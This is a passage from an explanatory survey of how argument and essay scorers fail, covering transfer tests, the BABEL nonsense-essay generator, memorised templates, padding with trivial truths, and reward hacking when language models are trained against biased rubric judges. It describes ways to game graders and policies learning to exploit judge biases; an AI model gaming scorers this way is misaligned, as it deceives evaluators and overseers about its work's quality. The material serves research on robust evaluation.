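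The experiment used four models, each trained separately on each dataset and tested on all 17. Three of them, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, are small language models long used as standard baselines. The fourth, WRAP, had extra training to help it recognise arguments on new topics. The models were scored by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for arguments and for other sentences. Random guessing would score about 0.5.

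The best model for each dataset averaged 0.79 when the training and test sentences came from the same dataset. When they came from different datasets, 97 per cent of the results were below that average, 62 per cent were below 0.65, and 8 per cent were below 0.5. One exception was a model trained on scientific papers about sustainable development, which scored 0.82 on medical abstracts.

Feger and colleagues also trained the models on 16 datasets at once and tested them on the one left out. In another experiment, they removed punctuation and common words such as "the", "should" and "because", which make up about half of each sentence. The table gives the best score of the four models on five of the datasets:

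| Test dataset | Trained on the same dataset | Trained on the other 16 | Trained on the same dataset, common words removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student essays (Stab and Gurevych) | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Medical abstracts | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| US presidential debates | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| UKP corpus | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Online debates labelled by keyword | 0.96 | 0.57 | 0.59 |

The last row has the highest score and the largest drops. Its labels depend on whether a sentence contains one of five markers, such as "so", "if" or "but". A model can learn these markers almost perfectly without learning anything that helps it elsewhere.

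The last column shows how well the models scored when given only topic words. Removing the common words turns statement 2 of the bus text into something like "electric buses cost run" and statement 4 into something like "electric buses cost buy", so a reader could no longer tell the reason from the objection. Yet the best score on the medical abstracts fell by only 0.02. Feger and colleagues conclude that the models often rely on the topic of a sentence.

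Removing the common words also made little difference to BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT when they were tested across datasets, but this is weaker evidence because their scores had little room to fall. They averaged only 0.56 to 0.58 across all pairings before the change. WRAP's score fell the most, from 0.61 to 0.56, which suggests that its extra training had led it to rely somewhat on the removed words.

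Poor transfer could also come from the datasets' different definitions of an argument, not just from shortcuts. Even among datasets labelled for claims, a claim may be a conclusion, a stance or any argumentative statement. A model that had learned one definition perfectly would still score lower under another. The fairest comparison would be with people who had learned one dataset's guidelines and then labelled sentences from another. If they also scored about 0.65, much of the drop would come from the definitions.

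None of the four models is a large prompted language model, so the study is not evidence that current judges would fail in the same way. But it does show that a good score on held-out sentences from the same dataset is not enough to validate a scorer. A developer who plans to score council papers should test the scorer on them, using labels that follow the developer's own definitions.

### Changing one thing at a time

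Transfer tests change the topic, the writers and often the definitions all at once, which makes a drop hard to explain. A controlled edit changes one feature of a text and leaves the rest alone. If the edit affects only the style, the score should hold. If it breaks the reasoning, the score should fall. These edits to the bus text do both:

| Edit | Effect | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
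| Statement 3 becomes "On one route, a trial reduced spending on fuel and maintenance by 30 per cent" | The wording changes | Hold |
| Statement 3 moves in front of statement 2 | The order changes | Hold |
| In statement 3, "cut" becomes "raised" | The evidence contradicts statement 2 | Fall |
| Statement 5 becomes "A state grant covers the bus shelters" | Nothing answers the objection about price | Fall |
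| The question becomes "Should the city build a tram line?" | The text no longer answers the question | Fall |

The third edit is especially useful because it changes a single word, so a scorer that relied on length, vocabulary or the presence of a percentage would hardly change its score. A scorer that used only presence criteria might give all five versions full marks.

An unreliable scorer's scores can also vary at random, so testing one text is not enough. A developer could make two versions of each of 100 texts, one reworded and one with broken reasoning, and count how often the reworded version scores higher. If the scorer couldn't tell them apart, this would happen about 50 times. Comparing two edited versions is better than comparing an edited text with its original, because editing may itself leave traces that affect the score.

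Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, ran a large test of this kind on mathematical reasoning traces. They started from the solutions in ProcessBench and had GPT-4o make eight kinds of edit, four that should preserve the meaning and four that should lower the score. They then compared the scores from two process reward models, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. For Qwen they used the lowest step score, and for Skywork the score of the last step. The table gives the average change on a scale from 0 to 1:

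| Edit | Qwen | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Use more words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Use fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Replace the question with an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Change the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Add an unsupported assumption to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

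Both scorers passed the style test. Rewording the text or changing its length moved the vast majority of scores by less than 0.1. The results for the other four edits were much less consistent. Adding an unsupported assumption to a step lowered Skywork's scores by only 0.15 on average, but lowered Qwen's by 0.78. Removing the question hardly changed Qwen's scores.

The averages also hide failures. When a trace contained an unsupported assumption, Qwen usually either scored it near zero or left its score nearly unchanged. If every score had fallen by exactly 1 or 0, an average fall of 0.78 would mean that Qwen had missed the fault in 22 per cent of traces.

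Tiwari and colleagues report contradictory results for answers paired with unrelated questions. In the main discussion, they describe Skywork as reliably penalising the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, and Qwen as largely failing to do so. The averages in their appendix, however, show a larger drop in score for Qwen. The two scorers have different weaknesses, but a developer couldn't use this study to decide which is better at detecting an answer to the wrong question.

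Three of the four damaging edits change or remove the question and leave the reasoning as it was. In Lee and Hockenmaier's terms, they mainly test groundedness. A scorer built only to judge step validity could reasonably give the same score after these edits, because 3 + 3 is still 6 under any question. Only the unsupported assumption changes the trace, and it may not damage the reasoning. In one example, GPT-4o added the assumption that two numbers were both greater than 20, and the calculation continued unchanged. A stronger test of reasoning would change a step so that the next one no longer followed.

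The edits do not fully support Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion that these scorers detect fluency instead of checking reasoning. Changing only the numbers in the question leaves the trace just as fluent, yet it lowered Qwen's score by 0.85, so that scorer must be comparing the trace with the question in some way. Tiwari and colleagues' conclusion relies more on an experiment, covered in a later section, in which they trained a model to raise the scores.

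Anyone repeating the test should use texts that start with high scores. ProcessBench includes faulty solutions, and if a solution already scores 0.1, its score can't fall by much, however badly an edit damages it. The edits also need careful checking. Tiwari and colleagues had GPT-4o check every edit but inspected by hand only those that moved the score by more than 0.5. This could remove bad edits that made a scorer look unstable while leaving those that didn't affect the score.

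### Machine-written text

A scorer that passes these tests on human writing may still misjudge text by language models. Developers built and checked many essay scorers on human writing, where some features go together, but models can produce those features separately. A student usually needs some skill to write 500 words without a grammatical mistake, while a model can do it without any skill that bears on the argument.

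*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model essays on the same questions. The human essays were 1,039 contributions to *New York Times* debates and 448 longer contributions to *Boston Review* forums. Five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax families, wrote 23,381 essays. A language model then labelled each paragraph's role, such as thesis, support, rebuttal or proposal.

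The models' essays followed a more fixed pattern. They tended to open with a direct claim, give some support and end with a proposal. The table shows what came after a paragraph of support when the models received only the question:

| Next paragraph | *New York Times*: people | *New York Times*: models | *Boston Review*: people | *Boston Review*: models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More support | 50.5% | 36.0% | 54.5% | 29.7% |
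| A proposal | 12.3% | 29.4% | 7.2% | 17.7% |

People were more likely to keep developing their support, while the models moved on to a proposal more than twice as often as people did. Asking the models for varied essays, or giving them a human writer's main argument, background and tone, didn't change the overall pattern much. Because the figures count paragraphs, they don't necessarily mean that the models gave less support in total. A newspaper contributor may use three short paragraphs for support that a model fits into one.

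Human writers also more often supported their arguments with a particular case or a concrete measure, such as bicycle lanes physically separated from traffic. Models more often relied on abstract principles, unnamed research and hedged statements. Among *New York Times* essays with the same main argument, 41.0 per cent of the human writers' supporting points were unique, compared with 9.1 per cent of the models'. A scorer that marks one essay at a time can't detect this repetition, so it would give an essay the same mark however many others gave the same reasons.

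Model assistance also changes the kind of evidence people use. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of the participants, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini, and about half of those 55 used it heavily. GPT-4o then labelled the types of argument in the essays. People writing without a model relied more on personal experience, while the heavy users' essays contained more statistics and expert opinion. The heavy users chose how much to rely on the model, so they may have differed from the others to begin with.

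A rubric that asks for "data or expert sources" would favour the heavy users' essays. That preference would sometimes be right, since one person's experience is weak evidence about money and happiness in general, but it would be wrong if the statistics were invented or irrelevant.

An older comparison shows how far automated and human scores can diverge on model text. Zhong, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Essays with GRE Analytical Writing Assessment*, had ten models write 2,000 essays for a test that US graduate schools use in admissions. Professional raters marked them from 0 to 6 without knowing that models had written any of them. ETS's automated scorer, e-rater, marked the same essays. These are the average scores for five of the models:

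| Model | Human raters | e-rater | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | 4.78 | 5.08 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 4.67 | 5.32 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4 | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.17 | 4.96 | 0.79 |
| Llama 1 13B | 1.82 | 4.04 | 2.22 |

E-rater gave all ten models a higher average score than the human raters did. The gap was largest for Llama 1, the weakest model. Human raters scored 1.5 per cent of its essays 4 or higher, while e-rater scored 78.5 per cent that high. Because the gap varies so much between models, subtracting a fixed amount from e-rater's scores would not correct them.

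Zhong and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' nearly faultless language and shallow meaning. This is plausible because the features that e-rater measures include errors in grammar, usage and punctuation, and average word length. Its "development" feature is the logarithm of the average length of the essay's sections. Longer sections in a student's essay may well contain more developed ideas, but a model can write a long section without developing any ideas. The next section covers the extreme case, fluent nonsense.

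The models in that study are now old, and e-rater is not a language-model judge. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (September 2026), Isley, Gaebler and Goel used a newer kind of scorer to study real applications. They examined 7,462 applications to a US master's programme in public policy from 2020 to 2025. In the final year of that period, a commercial detector flagged at least one essay as AI-written for 56 per cent of applicants, although the programme prohibited this.

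A language model marked each essay on grammar, style, clarity, response to the prompt, voice, commitment to public service and leadership. The researchers weighted these seven marks to predict ratings by five admissions officers, and the weighted total correlated with those ratings at 0.70. Average scores rose after the release of ChatGPT, mostly because of gains in grammar, style and clarity, with smaller gains in the other four. None of the seven criteria covers whether an essay's reasons support its conclusion, so the study can't show whether the applicants' arguments improved.

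The human ratings in this study were not a neutral standard either, because officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected of being AI-written. After adjusting for the automated quality score, the detector's verdict and the applicant's background, Isley and colleagues found that an essay's rating fell by about 0.11 for each step up a six-step scale of suspicion. The detector's verdict had no clear effect once they accounted for suspicion. A gap between automated and human scores could therefore mean that the automated scores for model text were too high, or that the human raters marked it down for reasons unrelated to its quality.

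### Better arguments or better-looking ones

A model-written essay may score high because it is better argued, because it has more of the features that usually accompany good argument (such as clear paragraphs, an early thesis and a mention of the other side), or for both reasons.

Human preferences give the first explanation some support. In *CLEAR*, Huber and Niklaus (2025) had models rewrite argumentative texts to improve them. Automated scores for persuasiveness and coherence rose in nearly every case. Two reviewers who didn't know which version was which preferred the rewritten one 79 per cent of the time. But the reviewers had a background in computer science and gave only a single overall preference, so they may have been responding to the language rather than the argument.

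However, after a closer look at some of the rewritten texts, Huber and Niklaus conclude that the model did not appear to check the logic. One student essay claimed, without a proper explanation, that GPS trackers could confuse self-driving cars and make them drive down stairs. The model neither explained this doubtful claim nor removed it. In other texts that cited references, the model added invented ones. Such a rewrite could read better and score higher while its argument stayed the same or got worse.

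Kim and colleagues found an even stronger preference for model text among automated scorers. They compared human and model essays that made the same main argument. A language-model judge applying the 15 dimensions of Wachsmuth and colleagues favoured the model essay in 96.2 per cent of debates. When the judge saw only a one-sentence statement of the main argument, it favoured the model's version in 62.7 per cent. The difference must come from the rest of the essay, which contains the supporting reasons and most of the style. The judge still preferred the models' statements after the researchers paraphrased the human ones, so wording alone may not explain that preference. Kim and colleagues stress that they measured the diversity of arguments, not their quality.

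Separating the two explanations would take an experiment that varies style and argument independently. A researcher could prepare four versions of each text, in plain or polished prose and with sound or broken reasoning. These invented scores show one possible result for the bus text:

| | Sound reasoning | Broken reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prose | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| Polished prose | 4.5 | 4.2 |

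Polish raises the sound version's score by one mark. More seriously, broken reasoning lowers the score by 1.5 marks in plain prose but only 0.3 in polished prose, so the polish hides the fault. If the polished version with broken reasoning had scored 3.0, the scorer would still be overrating polish, but it would be penalizing the fault equally in both styles.

That experiment tests the scorer. To find out whether models argue better than people, researchers would also need to compare the arguments without their original prose. They could reduce each human and model essay to its claims and premises, have one person write them all up in the same style, and ask experts to rate the results blind. If the models' advantage disappeared, it had come from presentation. Otherwise, their essays had better reasons or organised them better, provided that weak arguments hadn't been repaired in the summarising.

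The experts would also need to check the evidence, since an invented statistic can make a summary look stronger. For the bus question, transport officials could verify the trial and the grant, then list the serious objections that each text leaves unanswered. A model-written essay would gain nothing for the style of its answer to the objection about purchase price, and would lose marks if it never mentioned where the buses would charge. The researchers should also ask the officials which texts they think a model wrote, to check whether suspicion affected the ratings.

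## Text written to please a fixed scorer

A writer who knows what a scorer rewards can supply that and little else. Ellis Page, who built the essay grader of the 1960s, distinguished the quality a grader cares about, such as good diction, from a measurable stand-in, such as the share of uncommon words. In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman (2020) compares such stand-ins to the books in someone's house. People who own many books are usually well read, but anyone can buy books without reading them.

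### Nonsense essays

Les Perelman, who ran writing programmes at MIT, was a long-standing critic of automated essay grading. Its defenders said that an expert could fool the software but a student couldn't. In 2014, Perelman and three undergraduates spent four weeks writing BABEL, a program meant to fool the software by turning one to three keywords into a long, meaningless essay. A typical sentence is "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration."

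All four graders that the team could get access to gave BABEL essays high scores. The most detailed results are for e-rater, which the team reached by paying for a practice version of the GRE, the graduate admissions test. On a scale from 1 to 6, it gave 16 of 38 essays a 6, including the one about gravity and pendulums. Perelman, in *BABEL Generator*, lists the score and length of each essay, which allows this count:

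| Length in words | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 600 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 600 to 949 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| 950 to 999 | 0 | 7 | 14 |

None of the essays made an argument, so the longer ones can't have scored higher for arguing better.

### The testing service's detector

For *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), two of whom worked at ETS, generated 106,239 BABEL essays across five writing tasks. The 2014 version of ETS's e-rater gave most of them a 4 or 5 and flagged none as unusual. A 2016 version gave lower scores on three of the tasks, but Cahill and colleagues agreed that the scores were still much too high.

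They attribute the high scores to the way e-rater adds up features that usually accompany good writing, without checking whether their values are normal. BABEL essays contain so many rare words that their vocabulary values don't overlap with those of student essays at all, but e-rater scores this as excellent vocabulary when it should flag it as a warning sign.

Cahill and colleagues therefore trained a classifier on the same features to separate BABEL essays from student essays. It made no mistakes on 41,260 held-out essays. They then ran it on 434,656 essays from real tests, and it flagged 90, according to their table. (Their abstract gives 76, the figure for one of the five tasks.) Human raters had given 89 of those 90 the lowest score or judged them impossible to score, so the detector would rarely harm a student who wrote in good faith. In a high-stakes test, a flagged essay would go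 to another human rater.

Perelman replied that the detector "solves a problem that does not exist", because no student can run BABEL in an exam room. But students can memorise rare words and pad their sentences, and he expects a detector built for BABEL to miss essays written this way. His strongest point is that if an essay with no meaning can get a 6, nothing in the formula requires meaning. The detector doesn't change how e-rater scores the essays it lets through.

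ETS also has a good case. On the real GRE, a human rater scores every essay too, and a second one scores it if the first disagrees with e-rater. Using the trick more sparingly seems to achieve little. In a 2014 study, ETS researchers replaced up to 5 per cent of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80 to 90 per cent of the scores stayed the same. Perelman objects that this is only ten words in a 200-word essay. But nearly all his essays that scored six were over 950 words long, and to write that much in 30 minutes, a student would have to type over 30 words a minute without stopping to think.

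BABEL shows that e-rater didn't measure argument, even though ETS's detector can catch BABEL essays. Neither experiment measured how much a coached student would gain. Cahill and colleagues concede that an essay with only some nonsense would be harder to detect. They also tried a more general test that averages how closely an essay's words are related in meaning. BABEL essays scored lower on average, but on a task that asked students to compare two sources, many student essays scored just as low.

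### Memorised templates

Some test takers do use a simpler method, which supports Perelman's view of where the risk lies. They memorise an essay with gaps and fill in the topic during the test. One template from the web contains the phrase "numerous other benefits in various fields" without naming any, so it would fit an essay on electric buses or any other topic.

*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector for the Pearson Test of English. It compares each response with a list of known templates and measures how much the test taker wrote independently. In a test on 106 responses, it flagged 32, all of which human labels confirmed as heavily templated, but missed another 23 heavily templated responses. The researchers, most of them at Pearson, accept such misses to avoid penalising honest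 test takers, though 32 cases are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. People also find the task hard. When two raters labelled 4,000 responses, they agreed on 77 per cent, with a kappa of 0.45.

The share of flagged responses jumped with each new version of the detector, then fell as test takers switched templates. Pearson withheld the dates and percentages, so outsiders can't tell how quickly this happened. The detector may also have done some good, because online coaches began telling test takers that a template is not enough and they must answer the question in correct English.

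### Neural graders

Neural networks, which learn from graded essays instead of using features chosen by a developer, did not solve the problem. Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested three neural graders on school essays. They estimated how much each word contributed to the score and deleted the least important words first. One grader's scores changed by less than 1 per cent when the essays lost 40 per cent of their words and much of their grammar. Yet adding three words to a 350-word essay could change the predicted score by 50 per cent.

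These seemingly opposite faults have the same cause. The score depended on a few words, largely regardless of context, so deleting the others barely changed it. Adding a word that often appeared in essays with a particular mark could move the score towards that mark. Unlike students, the researchers could inspect the graders' calculations. They also built detectors that identified the altered essays with over 90 per cent accuracy in most cases.

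Newer graders may resist the crudest tricks. Walsh and Ivan (2026), in *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, tested a grader that uses GPT-5-series models to score short answers about handling situations at work or college. Pasting in a second copy of the answer lowered the average score from 3.11 to 2.82 out of 5. The same change had raised an earlier neural grader's scores by 0.93 points on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77 per cent longer but left the average score almost unchanged.

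One addition, a stock sentence promising a respectful and non-judgmental approach, did raise the average to 3.28, though it didn't describe what the student would do. The gain is small, but templates rely on the same weakness. Walsh and Ivan work for the company that developed the grader. The answers averaged only 54 words, so the results may not apply to argumentative essays.

### Padding with true statements

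Claim checkers can reward padding too. Factual precision, the share of a text's claims that evidence supports, rises when a writer adds true claims, even if every false one stays. If evidence supports 8 of 10 claims, the score is 0.8. Adding ten trivial truths, such as "buses are vehicles", raises it to 18 of 20, or 0.9.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, measured how far this can go. They fine-tuned two language models on examples of trivial or repetitive biographies, without using the score in training. They then scored new biographies with FActScore, with and without their remedy, Core:

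| Biographies | FActScore (%) | With Core (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, normal | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

GPT-2, a weak model from 2019, wrote trivial statements and easily outscored a much more capable model that was writing normally. Repetition worked less well for GPT-2, probably because a model has to produce a true fact before it can repeat it.

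Core selects claims after the software has split the text and before it checks them:

1. The developer, or a language model, lists statements that are true of almost any subject, such as "this person exists".
2. A model estimates the probability *p* of each claim given those statements. The claim's weight is −log *p*, so an obvious claim gets a weight near 0 and a surprising one gets a high weight. With logarithms to base 2, a claim with a probability of 1/8 has a weight of 3.
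3. A program picks the set of claims with the highest total weight. It can't pick two claims if one follows from the other, and a minimum share of the claims must be faithful to the sentences they came from.
4. The claim checker scores only the selected claims.

In the bus text, "a trial on one route cut spending by 30 per cent" implies "there was a trial", so Core would count only one of the two claims, normally the more informative one. If the ten original claims in the earlier example were all distinct and informative, Core would discard the ten trivial truths and the score would return to 0.8.

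Core also lowers the scores of normal texts, by 4.4 points for biographies and from 83.4 to 71.3 per cent for medical answers. This is probably because ordinary writing includes many basic facts, which are usually correct and which Core tends to drop. The drop matters little when comparing texts that all go through Core, but the score no longer gives the share of all claims that are true.

A surprising claim isn't necessarily important, either. If the bus text added that a local artist had painted the trial buses, Core could give that claim as much weight as the 30 per cent saving. Jiang and colleagues let developers exclude irrelevant sentences, but a relevance check would still have to identify the paint as irrelevant to the decision.

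Another remedy is to measure what the text covers. *Beyond Precision* (2026) pairs factual precision with recall of important facts, using a list of facts from retrieved documents. A text that includes 6 of 10 equally important facts has a recall of 0.6, and trivial padding doesn't change that. Amatya and colleagues recommend that researchers also report the number of claims, which would make padding easier to spot.

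### Persuasion and fallacies

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Can You Trick the Grader?* that persuasive wording raised language-model judges' marks for incorrect mathematics solutions by up to 8 per cent on average.

Fallacies can also change a model's own answer. *Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) introduces LoFa, a benchmark of 1,952 factual questions, each paired with arguments for a wrong answer. The arguments use ten types of fallacy. One is that silicon must be the most abundant element in the Earth's crust because sand is mostly silicon dioxide. The correct answer is oxygen.

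A model first has to answer the question correctly and then avoid accepting the false claim when it comes without an argument. It then faces up to three arguments that use the same fallacy, and has to answer the question again after each one. Its resistance score is the percentage of these cases in which it never switches to the wrong answer. These are averages over the benchmark's four sets of questions:

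| Model | All ten fallacies | Equivocation | Appeal to authority | Circular reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77 | 29 | 80 | 93 |
| GPT-4 | 84 | 80 | 67 | 89 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89 | 87 | 80 | 93 |

Equivocation means using a word in two senses, as when a writer switches between the two meanings of "cost" in the bus text. Llama usually gave in to equivocation but resisted circular reasoning well. GPT-4 was weakest against appeals to authority. On one set of questions, telling GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but slightly lowered it for appeals to authority.

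LoFa was published in June 2026 but tested models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to current models. Its arguments contained invented facts as well as fallacies, so a model may have changed its answer because of the false evidence rather than the faulty reasoning. Comparing each argument with a version that used the same invented facts but no fallacy would separate the two effects. LoFa also tests how a model answers questions rather than how it scores arguments, and a model that keeps its answer might still give a fallacious argument a high mark.

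### Signs that can't stand in for the argument

Good arguments often come with length, rare words, stock phrases, true statements and expert support, but a writer can produce any of these without making a good argument. A scorer that counts them is therefore reliable only while writers have no reason to add them without improving the argument.

Agreement with a reference answer is much harder to fake. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (2026) tested language models that judge whether an answer agrees with a reference. Attempts to manipulate these models lowered the scores in every experiment except those with one small model on one set of questions. A writer who doesn't know the right answer can't easily produce one that matches it. The bus question has no reference answer, so its scorer lacks this protection.

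Writing to please a scorer can also improve the text. In *Review Arcade* (2026), a language model revised research papers over ten rounds of feedback from a language-model reviewer. Scores rose significantly when the model worked under constraints. When it was free to invent evidence, 36 per cent of scores rose and 28 per cent fell, perhaps because it rarely invented any. The study leaves open whether the higher scores reflect better papers or successful gaming of the reviewer.

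## Models trained against the scorer

Perelman's team set out to fool e-rater. Training a language model to score well can also produce text that fools the scorer, even if nobody intends it, because training makes the model more likely to write whatever scored well before.

### How a score becomes a reward

The policy is the model being trained, and the training score determines which of its answers are reinforced. Researchers use a separate, stronger reference score only to check progress. Exploitation, also called reward hacking, occurs when the training score rises but the reference score or performance on the true goal does not.

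Most of the studies below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same question, the scorer marks them, and each answer gets an advantage:

advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training then makes the words of answers with a positive advantage more probable and the words of the others less probable. Suppose four answers to the bus question score 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.7. The mean is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the last answer's advantage is 0.15/0.087, or about 1.7. If it had scored 0.52, its advantage would still be about 1.7, because its distance from the mean and the standard deviation would shrink by the same factor. A tiny scoring error can therefore have a large effect on training when the answers would otherwise score the same.

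The advantage also applies to the whole answer, so training can make a useless sentence more likely when the sentences around it are good. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured this on answers that models wrote from retrieved passages. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would have changed, it would have raised the probability of 75.5 per cent of those that the model had written itself and the passages supported, 72.0 per cent of those copied from the passages, and 58.8 per cent of the empty ones, such as "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song.

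### Quality, bias and noise

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into three parts:

score = true quality + bias + noise

Random noise in the scores tends to average out over thousands of answers, but bias depends on the text, so a policy can raise it by writing differently. GRPO uses only the total score, so a gain of 0.1 from a phrase the judge happens to score highly has the same effect as a gain of 0.1 from a better reason. The phrase is often easier to produce. A policy can call its own analysis "balanced and thorough" in any answer, but to strengthen the bus text it would need evidence from more routes, which may not exist.

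In ordinary training, nobody can observe the three parts separately, so Wang and colleagues added a known bias. One judge scored each answer against a rubric, and a second added a bonus of 0.5 if the answer had a chosen feature. The feature was particular words, a particular format, a blessing, or self-praise. They trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with one bonus at a time on two sets of tasks, general instructions (VerInstruct) and health questions (HealthBench).

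Exploitation occurred in six of the eight runs. The score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it levelled off or fell. The table shows when this began:

| Tasks | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health questions | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
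| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio compares how common the feature was in good and poor answers during the first 60 steps. If self-praise appeared in 20 of 100 good answers and 33 of 100 poor ones, the odds would be 20/80 and 33/67, and their ratio about 0.51. Within each set of tasks, exploitation began later when the ratio was lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature early if it tends to appear in answers that are good anyway. The pattern comes from only six runs, but it also held with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0.

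Features such as an early thesis usually accompany good arguments, so a scorer's bias towards them can look harmless. But a model trained against the scorer may learn to exploit that bias before any other.

Once exploitation began, the feature usually spread quickly. The exception was the format bonus, probably because the format was hard for the model to produce. When asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B succeeded 66 per cent of the time, compared with at least 95 per cent for the other features. No exploitation occurred with the format bonus on health questions or the blessing bonus on instructions, though it might have with longer training.

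Exploitation also hurt performance on HealthBench. Training without a bonus raised the model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with the self-praise bonus lowered it to 36.1. But on Arena-Hard, a general test in which a language model compares answers, the policy trained on instructions scored higher with the self-praise bonus (10.5) than without a bonus (8.5). Wang and colleagues suspect that the comparing model may share some of the preferences that the policy had learned to satisfy.

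The experiment shows that training can find a judge's bias and how the timing of this varies. It does not show how often this happens with ordinary judges, because a separate 0.5 bonus for one feature is an unusually clear target, while real judges have many overlapping biases. The judge without the bonus is also only a stand-in for true quality.

### Measuring exploitation

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied judges with no added bias. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on about 12,500 medical questions in some runs and 19,800 science questions in others. Each question had its own rubric, and the training score was the weighted share of the rubric's criteria that a judge marked as met.

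One study compared a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge is much cheaper to run, which is partly why developers still use judges like it. A panel of three other models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the same answers using the same rubrics to provide a reference score. Each panel member agreed with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another in published studies.

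The exploitation rate measures how much of what the policy has just gained is false. A new credit is a criterion that the training judge considers met now but did not 25 training steps earlier. The rate is:

exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panel members reject / weight of all new credits

Suppose the training judge newly credits 40 criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects 26 of them. The rate is 26/40, or 65 per cent. If those 26 criteria had a weight of 1 and the other 14 had a weight of 3, the rate would be 26/68, or 38 per cent.

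The first two columns of figures below describe the judges' verdicts on the policy's answers before training, compared with the panel's majority vote. The last describes training:

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel | Wrong credits, share of all verdicts | Exploitation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
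| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The judge agrees with the panel on 83 per cent of all verdicts, but by the end of the medical run, the panel unanimously rejected almost two thirds of the judge's new credits. The second figure matters more to a developer deciding whether to continue training, because new credits drive the training score up.

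With the weak judge, the training score rose sharply in both fields, while the reference score rose much less and then levelled off. With the strong judge, both scores rose together. On HealthBench, the policy trained on medical questions with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended.

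Mahmoud and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds because a new credit counts as wrong only if all three panel members reject it. They also conclude that a strong judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. The flat rates of 15 to 28 per cent are weaker evidence for this than the rising ones. A policy's answers vary between checkpoints and any judge makes mistakes, so some new credits would be wrong even if the policy had learned nothing about the judge, though this explains a rising rate less well.

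### Three kinds of judging error

Across the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 wrong credits. GPT-5.4 described why each one was wrong, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into three kinds of error. The examples here are invented criteria for the bus text:

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion asks for the purchase price and a way to pay it, and the text gives only the price |
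| The judge treats something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks why one route is a fair guide to the fleet, and the text only reports the trial |
| The judge accepts something related but less specific or different | 29.4% | The criterion asks for the saving on fuel and maintenance, and the text says that electric buses are efficient |

All three errors let a policy earn full credit for less than the criterion requires. If "Electric buses cost more to buy" earns full credit on a criterion that requires both price and funding, mentioning the grant does not raise the training score.

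The second kind could be especially common with arguments. Sensible readers routinely fill in unstated warrants, so a judge may do the same without noticing that the criterion requires the writer to state them.

The weak judge wrongly gave credit about seven times as often as the strong one, but the three kinds of error occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from the weaknesses of a particular model. They may be right, but the same model wrote all the descriptions, which could have made the two judges' mistakes look more alike than they were.

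### A good judge and an incomplete rubric

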